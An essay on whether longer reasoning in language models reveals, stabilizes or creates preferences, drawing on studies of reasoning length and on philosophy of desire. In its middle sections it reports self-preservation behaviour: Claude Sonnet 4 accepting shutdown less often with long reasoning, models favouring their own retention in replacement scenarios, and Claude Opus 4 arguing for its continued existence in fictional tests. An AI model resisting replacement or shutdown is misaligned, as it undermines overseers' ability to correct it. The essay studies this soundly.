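Sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). The first result may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions much more than the length of the reasoning.

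Comparing attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for the difficulties a particular attempt runs into. An attempt that starts with a good idea can finish quickly. One that reaches a contradiction has to back up and try something else, and might end with any answer. In that case, the attempt is long because the model was already in trouble. The questions themselves could also make longer attempts more variable. A short argument may exist for only one or two of the options, while a long enough argument can make any of them look plausible, whichever model writes it.

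Long traces are also a stronger sign of error in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted several models' solutions to 500 math problems by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3 percent of the time at its best length but 44.4 percent of the time in the longest tenth of its solutions. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which routinely writes very long traces, was right 84.4 percent of the time in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. Across four other benchmarks, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that length was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right.

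Some of the harm comes from failed attempts in a long trace rather than from its length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) deleted these attempts from models' traces and had the models continue without them, which substantially improved accuracy. The failed attempts must have been causing errors in later steps.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared requesting longer reasoning with letting models choose their own length on the same tasks. One task asked a trivial question, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but added irrelevant probability statements. The answer was always 2. When DeepSeek-R1 chose its own length and the prompt had five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest attempts to 30 percent on its longest. Requesting more reasoning did not cause a similar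 drop, which suggests that R1 mostly reasoned at length on attempts that were already going wrong. Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both cases. It was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy was 85 to 90 percent with a large requested budget, so the extra reasoning itself probably did harm.

Another task in the same study shows how more integration can make a decision worse. Models predicted students' grades from facts including hours of study, hours of sleep and levels of stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. It was using more of its beliefs about students in each decision, as integration requires, but giving the less predictive ones too much weight. Showing the model examples of real students with their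 grades largely fixed this.

### Asking for more, and forcing more

Other experiments also found that requested reasoning tends to make answers steadier, at least when the question has a right answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 logic problems about what is in front of or behind what, each in two equivalent versions. Moving from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points and the share of pairs with matching answers by 16.8 points. On the longest problems, that share fell to 78 percent at low effort but stayed almost perfect at medium and high effort. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in six sizes of Qwen3 and found that reasoning improved accuracy and agreement across paraphrases, although many answers still changed with the wording.

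Shopping recommendations are closer to the question of what a model wants, because no product is the correct answer. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) sent the same request to two companies' models repeatedly and measured how much the recommendations overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). When reasoning effort went from low to high, the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for one model and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for the other. The paper estimates that effort itself raised overlap by about 0.005 for the first model and lowered it by about 0.015 for the second, both well within the margin of error. This is only one kind of task, but it suggests that reasoning makes answers more consistent by leading attempts toward the same correct solution, and so has little effect when there isn't one.

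A model with a reasoning budget can still stop early, but in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced models to keep reasoning. Each time a model tried to stop, they replaced the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait". They used three small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1.

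The smallest model normally used 385 tokens per problem on a set of grade-school math problems and got 82.2 percent right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3 percent with about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent with nearly 16,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell on harder math, a pattern similar to what Gekhman and colleagues saw when they lengthened a trace with meaningless filler.

Ghosal and colleagues also measured how widely the smallest model's final answers varied, using entropy, which is 0 when the answer is always the same and grows as more answers become likely. On the grade-school problems, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew to about 6,100 tokens. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from 1.3 equally likely answers to 16. For each measurement, they sampled several final answers from the same partial trace, so the answers became more varied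 even when the reasoning before them was identical.

They argue that even the early gains in accuracy were partly an illusion. Suppose a model's answers fall on a line in a bell curve with variance s², centered a distance d from the best answer, and suppose the reward for an answer falls off around the best one in a bell curve with variance r². The model's average reward is then proportional to

(1/√(r² + s²)) × exp(−d²/(2(r² + s²))).

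In this toy model, if d is 3 and r is 1, an unvarying model (s² = 0) almost always misses. The average reward is about 18 times higher when s² is 8, the best value, and falls by half from that peak when s² is 99. The average aim does not improve in either case. An archer whose aim is off to one side will sometimes hit the target with a shaky hand, but a very shaky hand sends arrows everywhere.

The toy model can reproduce a rise and fall, but it doesn't prove that the real model improved for the same reason, since a model that checks its arithmetic may also find real mistakes. There is better evidence that variation caused much of the loss in accuracy. When the researchers had the model write many separate traces totaling 16,000 tokens and took the most common answer, accuracy rose about 10 points above the usual level, whereas a single 16,000-token trace left it almost 12 points below. Voting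 cancels scattered errors but not consistent ones, as in Hägele and colleagues' ensembles.

Hägele and colleagues reasonably object that inserting "Wait" may not resemble what a model does when it reasons at length on its own. Larger models may also behave differently. But the experiment shows that a model's answers don't always settle as it keeps reasoning. Past some point, making it continue can unsettle an answer it already had.

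### What errors can show about desires

*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, doesn't support this conclusion. A nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence above 0.999, but that score shouldn't reassure anyone that it has no goals of its own. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

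Sohl-Dickstein replied that the nearly perfect model would be much better to have, because when it did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, it wouldn't pursue the same one in every instance and over time. This reply works if an unwanted goal could show up only in the small remaining errors. But the measure compares answers to a target that the researchers chose, and a model could match that target on every exam question while wanting something the exam doesn't test. Hägele and colleagues make a related point against their own conclusion, saying they expect that if developers train a model toward the wrong target, the resulting consistent error will dominate as models improve. They believe their tasks had little error of this kind.

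*The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence" for the quantity in its conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in the later version, which is harder to confuse with having inconsistent goals.

The more basic problem with measuring desires this way is that they can't be correct or incorrect. For the questionnaires about shutdown and similar topics, the study counts whichever answer the questionnaire's makers labeled safe as correct. Under the rule in the table, a model that always objects to being shut down therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, and a model that objects one time in ten has 0.9. A model that never objects has no score, because it makes no errors. Yet the models that always object and never object give equally settled answers, and the model that objects one time in ten is nearly as settled.

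Variance alone can be measured without a target, so it is a better measure here. Hägele and colleagues measured it by removing the answer options from the questionnaires and letting models reply freely. They converted each final reply, without its reasoning, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how widely the 30 replies to each question spread. With a few exceptions, the spread was larger for questions that drew longer reasoning. Some of the spread probably reflects wording rather than opinion, because two replies that both accept being shut down get different numbers if their explanations differ.

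Even real variation in a model's answers doesn't imply variation in what it wants. In the charity example, the answers differed only because the model recalled the closed offices in some traces and not in others. Consistent answers can be just as misleading. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam with irrelevant passages inserted into some questions. The passages made models without a reasoning mode more likely to repeat the same answer, including wrong answers the passages had led them to. That consistency came from the passages, not from a settled view of economics. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent, but they were no more resistant to the passages, so their variation wasn't a step toward the right answer.

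### Questions about being switched off

Hägele and colleagues print several of Sonnet 4's answers to a two-option question about being disconnected. The model switched between the options on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this question because it had one of the highest variances in the set, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

One of these answers alone is almost no evidence about whether Sonnet 4 wants to continue, but together they rule out a strong preference that the model acts on whenever the question comes up. The model may weigh two considerations almost equally, attend to a different consideration each time, or have no preference and write whichever kind of reply its first few sentences lead to. Asking the same question more times wouldn't distinguish these explanations, though reading the reasoning traces might help test the second.

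Gema and colleagues examined how such answers change as reasoning gets longer, using 15 sets of AI safety questions written by earlier researchers. They reported in detail on one set, called Survival Instinct. A typical question tells the model that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, then asks whether it is okay with that. The figures below show how often each model's answer accepted being turned off.

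| Model | Short or no reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71–72% | 71–72% |

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question and wrote that it has no sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged some preference for continuing but discussed shutdown mainly in terms of whether it was still useful. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote about reluctance and concern in more emotional language, and often discussed whether the reluctance was real or simulated.

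These results are weaker evidence about a desire to continue than they may seem. Gema and colleagues selected this set of questions because it had a clear trend, and most of the other sets had flat or noisy ones. On Survival Instinct, only Sonnet 4 consistently gave fewer safe answers as its reasoning got longer. Sonnet 4's percentages are also averages over many questions, so a fall from 60 to 47 percent could mean that it firmly reversed its position on about one question in eight, or that it became a little less likely to accept shutdown on all of them. Its answers would be as settled as before only in the first case. Longer reasoning changed which answer Sonnet 4 tended to give, but the results don't show that its answers became more definite.

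For questions like these, "it isn't settled" may be the most accurate answer, and reasoning can make models worse at giving it. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested models on questions that had no determinate answer and on control questions that did. When models answered directly, they identified indeterminate questions 77.1 percent of the time. This rate fell step by step as they were told to deliberate more, to 62.1 percent with the longest reasoning, while accuracy on the control questions barely changed. The experiment didn't test questions about the models themselves. If the same thing happens with those, a model that reasons for longer about whether it minds being unplugged will more often arrive at a definite yes or no, and observers could think its preference had stabilized even if it had no definite preference.

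Newer models seem to describe themselves more consistently. *Section 5*, a summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model's interview answers about its own circumstances were the most consistent of seven generations. In every interview, the model also expressed high uncertainty about whether it matters morally, and in 83 percent it warned that its reports about itself might be unreliable because of its training. Consistently uncertain answers are easy to predict, but they leave open what, if anything, the model wants.

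Choices are a different kind of evidence from statements about feelings. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether an organization should replace one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points better. Each model faced each of 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted the scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it was that system, but switching when it was the replacement. A model that decided only by the scores would never do this, and one that chose at random with equal odds would do it in 25 percent of scenarios.

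| Model | Amount of reasoning | Role-dependent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 69.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | 41.6% |

In these two models, more reasoning made decisions depend much less on the assigned role, which is some support for stabilization. A model that reverses its recommendation when its role changes could be trying to avoid replacement, or it could be arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns. Neither explanation fits a model that makes the same recommendation in both roles, which could instead reflect a preference for the better system or for avoiding the trouble of switching. At high effort, though, gpt-oss-20b still reversed itself more often than if it had chosen at random.

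The result doesn't contradict Gema and colleagues', because the two studies tested different models and behaviors. Sonnet 4 described how it felt about its own shutdown, while gpt-oss-20b advised on a software upgrade in an assigned role. Neither response is direct evidence of a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which also has a model choose between continuing and stopping in invented scenarios, warns that choosing to continue does not show that a model has self-preservation as an objective.

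Changing the situation can distinguish a model's possible desires better than adding reasoning does. Migliarini and colleagues found that models reversed themselves less often when the prompt described the new system as a continuation of the old one, and more often when it described the two as competitors. In tests that Anthropic describes, which used fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, especially when the replacement did not share its values. If it wanted only to keep running, the replacement's values shouldn't have mattered. Its behavior fits better with wanting its values to continue, or with wanting both. Testing how it responds to being replaced by a successor with the same values would help distinguish these possibilities.

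## Whether longer reasoning reveals a desire or creates one

Longer reasoning can change a model's choices without making them any more or less repeatable. Imagine that a city lets a model choose between ash and oak trees for a new street. When it has to answer at once, it picks ash in 90 of 100 attempts. When it reasons for several pages first, it picks oak in 90 of 100. Ash trees grow faster, so they would shade the street sooner. But a beetle called the emerald ash borer has killed tens of millions of ash trees in North America, and the model can explain this when asked.

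The model may have wanted a shady street all along and only remembered the beetle while reasoning. It may have come to want something new as it reasoned, such as a home for wildlife, since oaks support many insects. Or the overall pattern of its choices may be all that determines what it wants, and the question of whether reasoning revealed or created the desire may have no answer. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have defended each of these views about people.

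### Finding out what one wanted

Full-information accounts of well-being give informed wishes more weight than actual ones. They hold that a person's good is, roughly, the life she would choose once she understood, in thought and in imagination, her circumstances and options (Norlin 1995, reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati). Actual wishes are a poor guide because someone may want a powerful drug without knowing what it will do to them in ten years.

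Richard Brandt (1979) proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and any desire that survives counts as rational. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. Someone who knew a city perfectly would have no use for a map, for example, but would still want their ordinary self to carry one. Michael Smith (1994), who had defended the action-based theory of desire, applied a similar idea to reasons for acting. He expected fully rational people to agree about what to do in the same circumstances.

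These are theories of what is good for people or what they have reason to do, so they don't imply that a person already has the wishes they would have if informed. The person who wants the drug does want it. What someone would want if informed is what they wanted all along only if their intrinsic values stay the same. The tree-planting model meets this condition if it valued lasting shade from the start.

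The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, put forward in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people have coherent preferences but act on them poorly at first, because a new task confuses them. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to match those preferences. On this view, the quick choice of ash is a beginner's mistake. But reasoning supplies only part of what Plott relied on. He studied settings such as markets, where people see the results of their choices and try again, while a model that reasons for ten pages doesn't see whether the tree it chose survives.

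It is also unclear why a considered answer should count for more than a quick one. A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by gwern, quotes an argument about watches that David Enoch made in 2005. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would be as good as any other. Enoch was writing about values in general, but his point applies to the street trees. If the model had a desire before it reasoned, we can ask whether long reasoning reflects that desire better than a quick answer does. If the reasoning creates the desire, we have no more reason to think the long answer is what the model really wants than to think the quick one is. Anyone who trusts the long answer more because it seems closer to what the model really wants has already assumed that reasoning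 discovers desires.

### The order in which facts arrive

Full-information accounts also assume that a fully informed advisor would reach one verdict. Sobel (1994) denies this in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Knowing all about a possible life includes knowing what it is like to live it, so an ideal advisor would have to experience each life it compares. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument as ruling out both ways of doing this. If the advisor remembers the lives it has already lived, they affect how it experiences the later ones. After a life of luxury, it might find a simple life dull, while a person who had known nothing else would not. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, it may judge differently on different occasions, and nothing determines which judgment counts.

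Rosati objected the following year that becoming fully informed could change a person's motives so much that the resulting advisor no longer cares about what the person cares about. Learning the same things in a different order could produce an advisor with yet another set of motives. The same worry applies to Brandt's repeated, vivid exposure to facts, since repetition can change a desire as well as test it.

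Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only against an advisor that must never make a mistake, and doubts that any moral theory could meet that standard. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis that the post discusses, has the advisor compare lives two at a time and use points to break ties, which should rank them accurately even if not with perfect precision. I think the most useful reply comes from a commenter on the post, who says that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can conclude that neither life is better for that person.

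In the street tree example, this would mean that a model whose verdict depends on the order of the facts has no settled preference between ash and oak, even if it argues firmly for one tree in each trace.

A language model that keeps no notes between conversations is close to Sobel's imaginary forgetful advisor, so a researcher can give it the same facts in every possible order and compare its verdicts.

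### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists think that people often have no stored preference to discover. The classic evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971. People often chose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. A person with one fixed value for each gamble would rank them the same way both times. On the constructed-preference view, people work out what they prefer while answering, using whatever the question draws their attention to.

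Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested what happens when people examine their reasons. In the first of two studies, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Then everyone rated the jams. The students who had analyzed their feelings about the jams agreed less with the experts, with a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

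The second study had 243 students choose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of thinking led to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler propose that analyzing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose, and that evaluating many attributes can make every option look moderately good, so people distinguish less between them.

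In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks give reasons for caution about the jam study. Most participants tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the tastes. In an early version, five people gave their reasons right after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to prove anything. Participants' ratings also closely matched their stated reasons. They may have been trying to look consistent, but they weren't confused about what they had just written.

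Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, that disagreeing with an expert about jam is not a mistake, so they measured how satisfied people were with their own choices. Forty-three women rated five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three with humorous pictures. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Each woman then chose a poster to keep, without the experimenter watching. Of those who had not given reasons, 95 percent took a painting, compared with 64 percent of those who had. About 25 days later, the researchers telephoned and asked questions such as whether the poster was on the wall and how much money it would take to buy it back. The women who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

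Lichtenstein and Slovic included the poster study in their collection *The Construction of Preference*, but its result only partly supports the idea that preferences are constructed. Wilson and colleagues think that the women who gave reasons adopted a new attitude, then drifted back to the way they usually judged pictures. They could drift back only if they already had a lasting preference, which thinking had hidden. The follow-up doesn't fully fit this explanation. Even among women who took a painting, those who had given reasons were less satisfied, so choosing a cat poster can't account for the whole difference.

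Research on choosing cars also suggests that people's preferences are stable. Some early experiments suggested that people chose better after a distraction than after careful thought, but a study with almost 400 participants found no difference. Newell and Shanks also describe experiments in which participants rated how much each feature of a car mattered to them. Most chose the car that their ratings favored, whether they decided immediately, after thinking or after a distraction.

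These experiments suggest one way reasoning could mislead a model. Wilson and colleagues argue that people give extra weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. A reasoning trace is made of words, so a consideration that is easy to write about, such as the insects in an oak, could count for more than it did in the quick answer. Similarly, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to give stress and sleep too much weight when predicting grades. The poster evidence applies less well to models. The women's return to their usual tastes suggested that those tastes were lasting, but a model returns to its quick answers in every new conversation, whatever its reasoning did.

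### The best overall interpretation

Interpretationists, of whom Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best known, hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Davidson's view that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn". Dennett held that any system whose behavior we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent really is a believer. To exclude thermometers, he added that attributing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

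The philosopher William Child distinguishes two versions of this view. In the constitutive version, wanting shade consists in being interpretable as wanting it, while in the weaker version the two merely always go together. Only the constitutive version rules out a hidden desire that explains why the interpretation works.

An interpretationist has no special reason to trust the model's long answers over its quick ones, because a good interpretation has to make sense of both. On one interpretation, the model always wants lasting shade but overlooks the beetle when it answers quickly. On another, it wants shade soon when it answers quickly and wildlife after it reasons. The first is simpler because it involves only one wish, and it is justified if it also predicts new choices. If both fit everything the model would ever do equally well, an interpretationist could say that there is no fact about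 which is right, rather than a fact we lack the evidence to find.

### Whether language models have desires at all

All of this assumes that a model has desires to reveal, create or interpret. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans, have desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its plans. Without the goal, little would connect that day's conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable theory that defines desire by dispositions to behave, or by interpretation, implies that such agents have desires. They also discuss theories that define desire through conscious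 pleasure, which would exclude any system that can't be conscious.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more doubtful. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires. Some evidence suggests they are. GPT-3, an old model, offered its partner more money in a bargaining game if it had previously played the partner's role. Coding agents now divide a goal into parts, test their work and revise plans that fail.

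Yet Goldstein and Levinstein see three problems with attributing desires to these agents. A user's prompt sets their goals, they start each session without memories of the last, and their behavior may come from competing influences with no clear priority. Raphaël Millière, whom they cite, argues that alignment training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Some of these points apply less to an agent that keeps notes between sessions. A goal from a prompt is also not obviously worse, since people take on goals from employers.

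Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires. Murray Shanahan and others point out that a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might contain a separate agent with its own desires, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behavior, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe.

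Each reply raises a problem in the case of the street trees. If each conversation contains a separate agent, the quick answers and the long ones come from different agents, so the long answers can't reveal what the agents behind the quick ones wanted. If the model only wants to please the user, its choice of oak may show what it expects the city to like.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a sceptical position on which models do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail on others, often after superficial changes. On that view, the traces may agree on oak because the training data contains many articles that compare street trees and end by recommending a hardy one. The model would be completing a familiar kind of article, and the agreement would not be evidence of a desire. However, Millière and Buckner warn that rewarding a model for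 predicting text in early training does not show that it only predicts text.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the general form of the sceptic's argument. For example, if a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should doubt that the student understands arithmetic. They reply that a failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability is the best explanation. Language models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", for instance, because they read tokens and not letters. They conclude that we can attribute beliefs and desires to models unless there is specific evidence against doing so, but that we should be much more careful about attributing consciousness.

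This reply works better for abilities than for desires. A counting question has a right answer, so we can call a miscount a slip and look for its cause. If a model picks ash under one wording and oak under another, there is no right answer to check against, so an observer has to judge from the model's other choices which pick, if either, was the slip.

### Three tests on the street trees

A first step is to collect 100 long reasoning traces, each from a separate conversation. If the model already wanted lasting shade, it should choose oak in nearly all the traces where it recalls the beetle. If it forms a preference as it reasons, small differences early in a trace could lead it to choose different trees. The traces may not converge, since Sonnet 4 switched sides on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

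The imagined model picked oak in 90 of 100 traces, but this is only weak evidence that it wanted oak's advantages all along. The traces all come from one set of weights, so they aren't independent, and they would also agree if the model formed the same new preference every time. Scattered verdicts would be more informative, once an observer had set aside the traces that missed the beetle, as in the charity example. The traces that agree on oak may also do so for different reasons. If 45 choose it for lasting shade and 45 for wildlife, the model's apparent wishes have not converged even though its choices have.

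Next, the researcher varies the order of the considerations. The model gets three facts one at a time and reasons after each: ash grows faster, the beetle kills ash, and oaks support more insects. The facts can be given in six orders, and swapping which tree the question names first makes 12 versions. The swap matters because reasoning increased some small models' bias toward the first option. With 50 traces for each version, the experiment needs 600 traces.

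If the model picks oak about 90 percent of the time in every version, the order of the considerations doesn't affect its choice. But if it picks oak 95 percent of the time when insects come first and 55 percent when speed of growth does, the order is helping to create the preference, which is what Rosati and Sobel warned of. A sceptic would see this as a sign that the model has no desire here, while a milder conclusion is that it has no settled preference between these two trees. Even a steady 90 percent wouldn't show that the preference existed before the reasoning, because a new wish to help wildlife could arise whenever insects come up.

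The most informative test asks for quick answers again, this time stating the beetle's effects in the prompt. If reasoning only reminded the model of the beetle, it should now pick oak at once. The test is much stronger with a second condition, in which the researcher tells the model that the nursery's ash trees resist the beetle and lets it reason at length. The table shows what three models with different wishes would usually choose.

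| Situation | Wants lasting shade throughout | Wants shade soon, then wildlife after reasoning | Wants lasting shade, then wildlife after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | Ash | Ash | Ash |
| Long reasoning | Oak | Oak | Oak |
| Quick answer, with the beetle stated | Oak | Ash | Oak |
| Long reasoning, with beetle-resistant ash | Ash | Oak | Oak |

All three models behave identically in the original experiment. Stating the beetle's effects identifies the model that only wanted shade soon, but not the model in the last column, whose quick answers change just as they would if reasoning had revealed a wish it had all along. Only the test with the resistant ash shows that this model no longer picks oak for shade.

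The researcher should also check that the model isn't just avoiding whichever tree the prompt criticizes. One way is to mention a drawback unrelated to shade, such as seeds that litter the pavement. If the model is just as quick to abandon ash because of the seeds, its switch after hearing about the beetle is weak evidence that it cares about shade.

Even a model in the last column may have already cared about wildlife and only needed a cue, as the stuck crossword solver needed someone to say "dreamt". Mentioning insects in the quick prompt doesn't settle the question, because the mention could bring out an old value or prompt a new one. Better evidence would come from quick choices on other subjects, such as whether to drain a pond or spray a meadow, in prompts that don't mention wildlife. If the model regularly protects wildlife in those choices, the best interpretation is that it cared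 about wildlife before it thought about the street. If it never does, its wish to help wildlife probably began during that reasoning.
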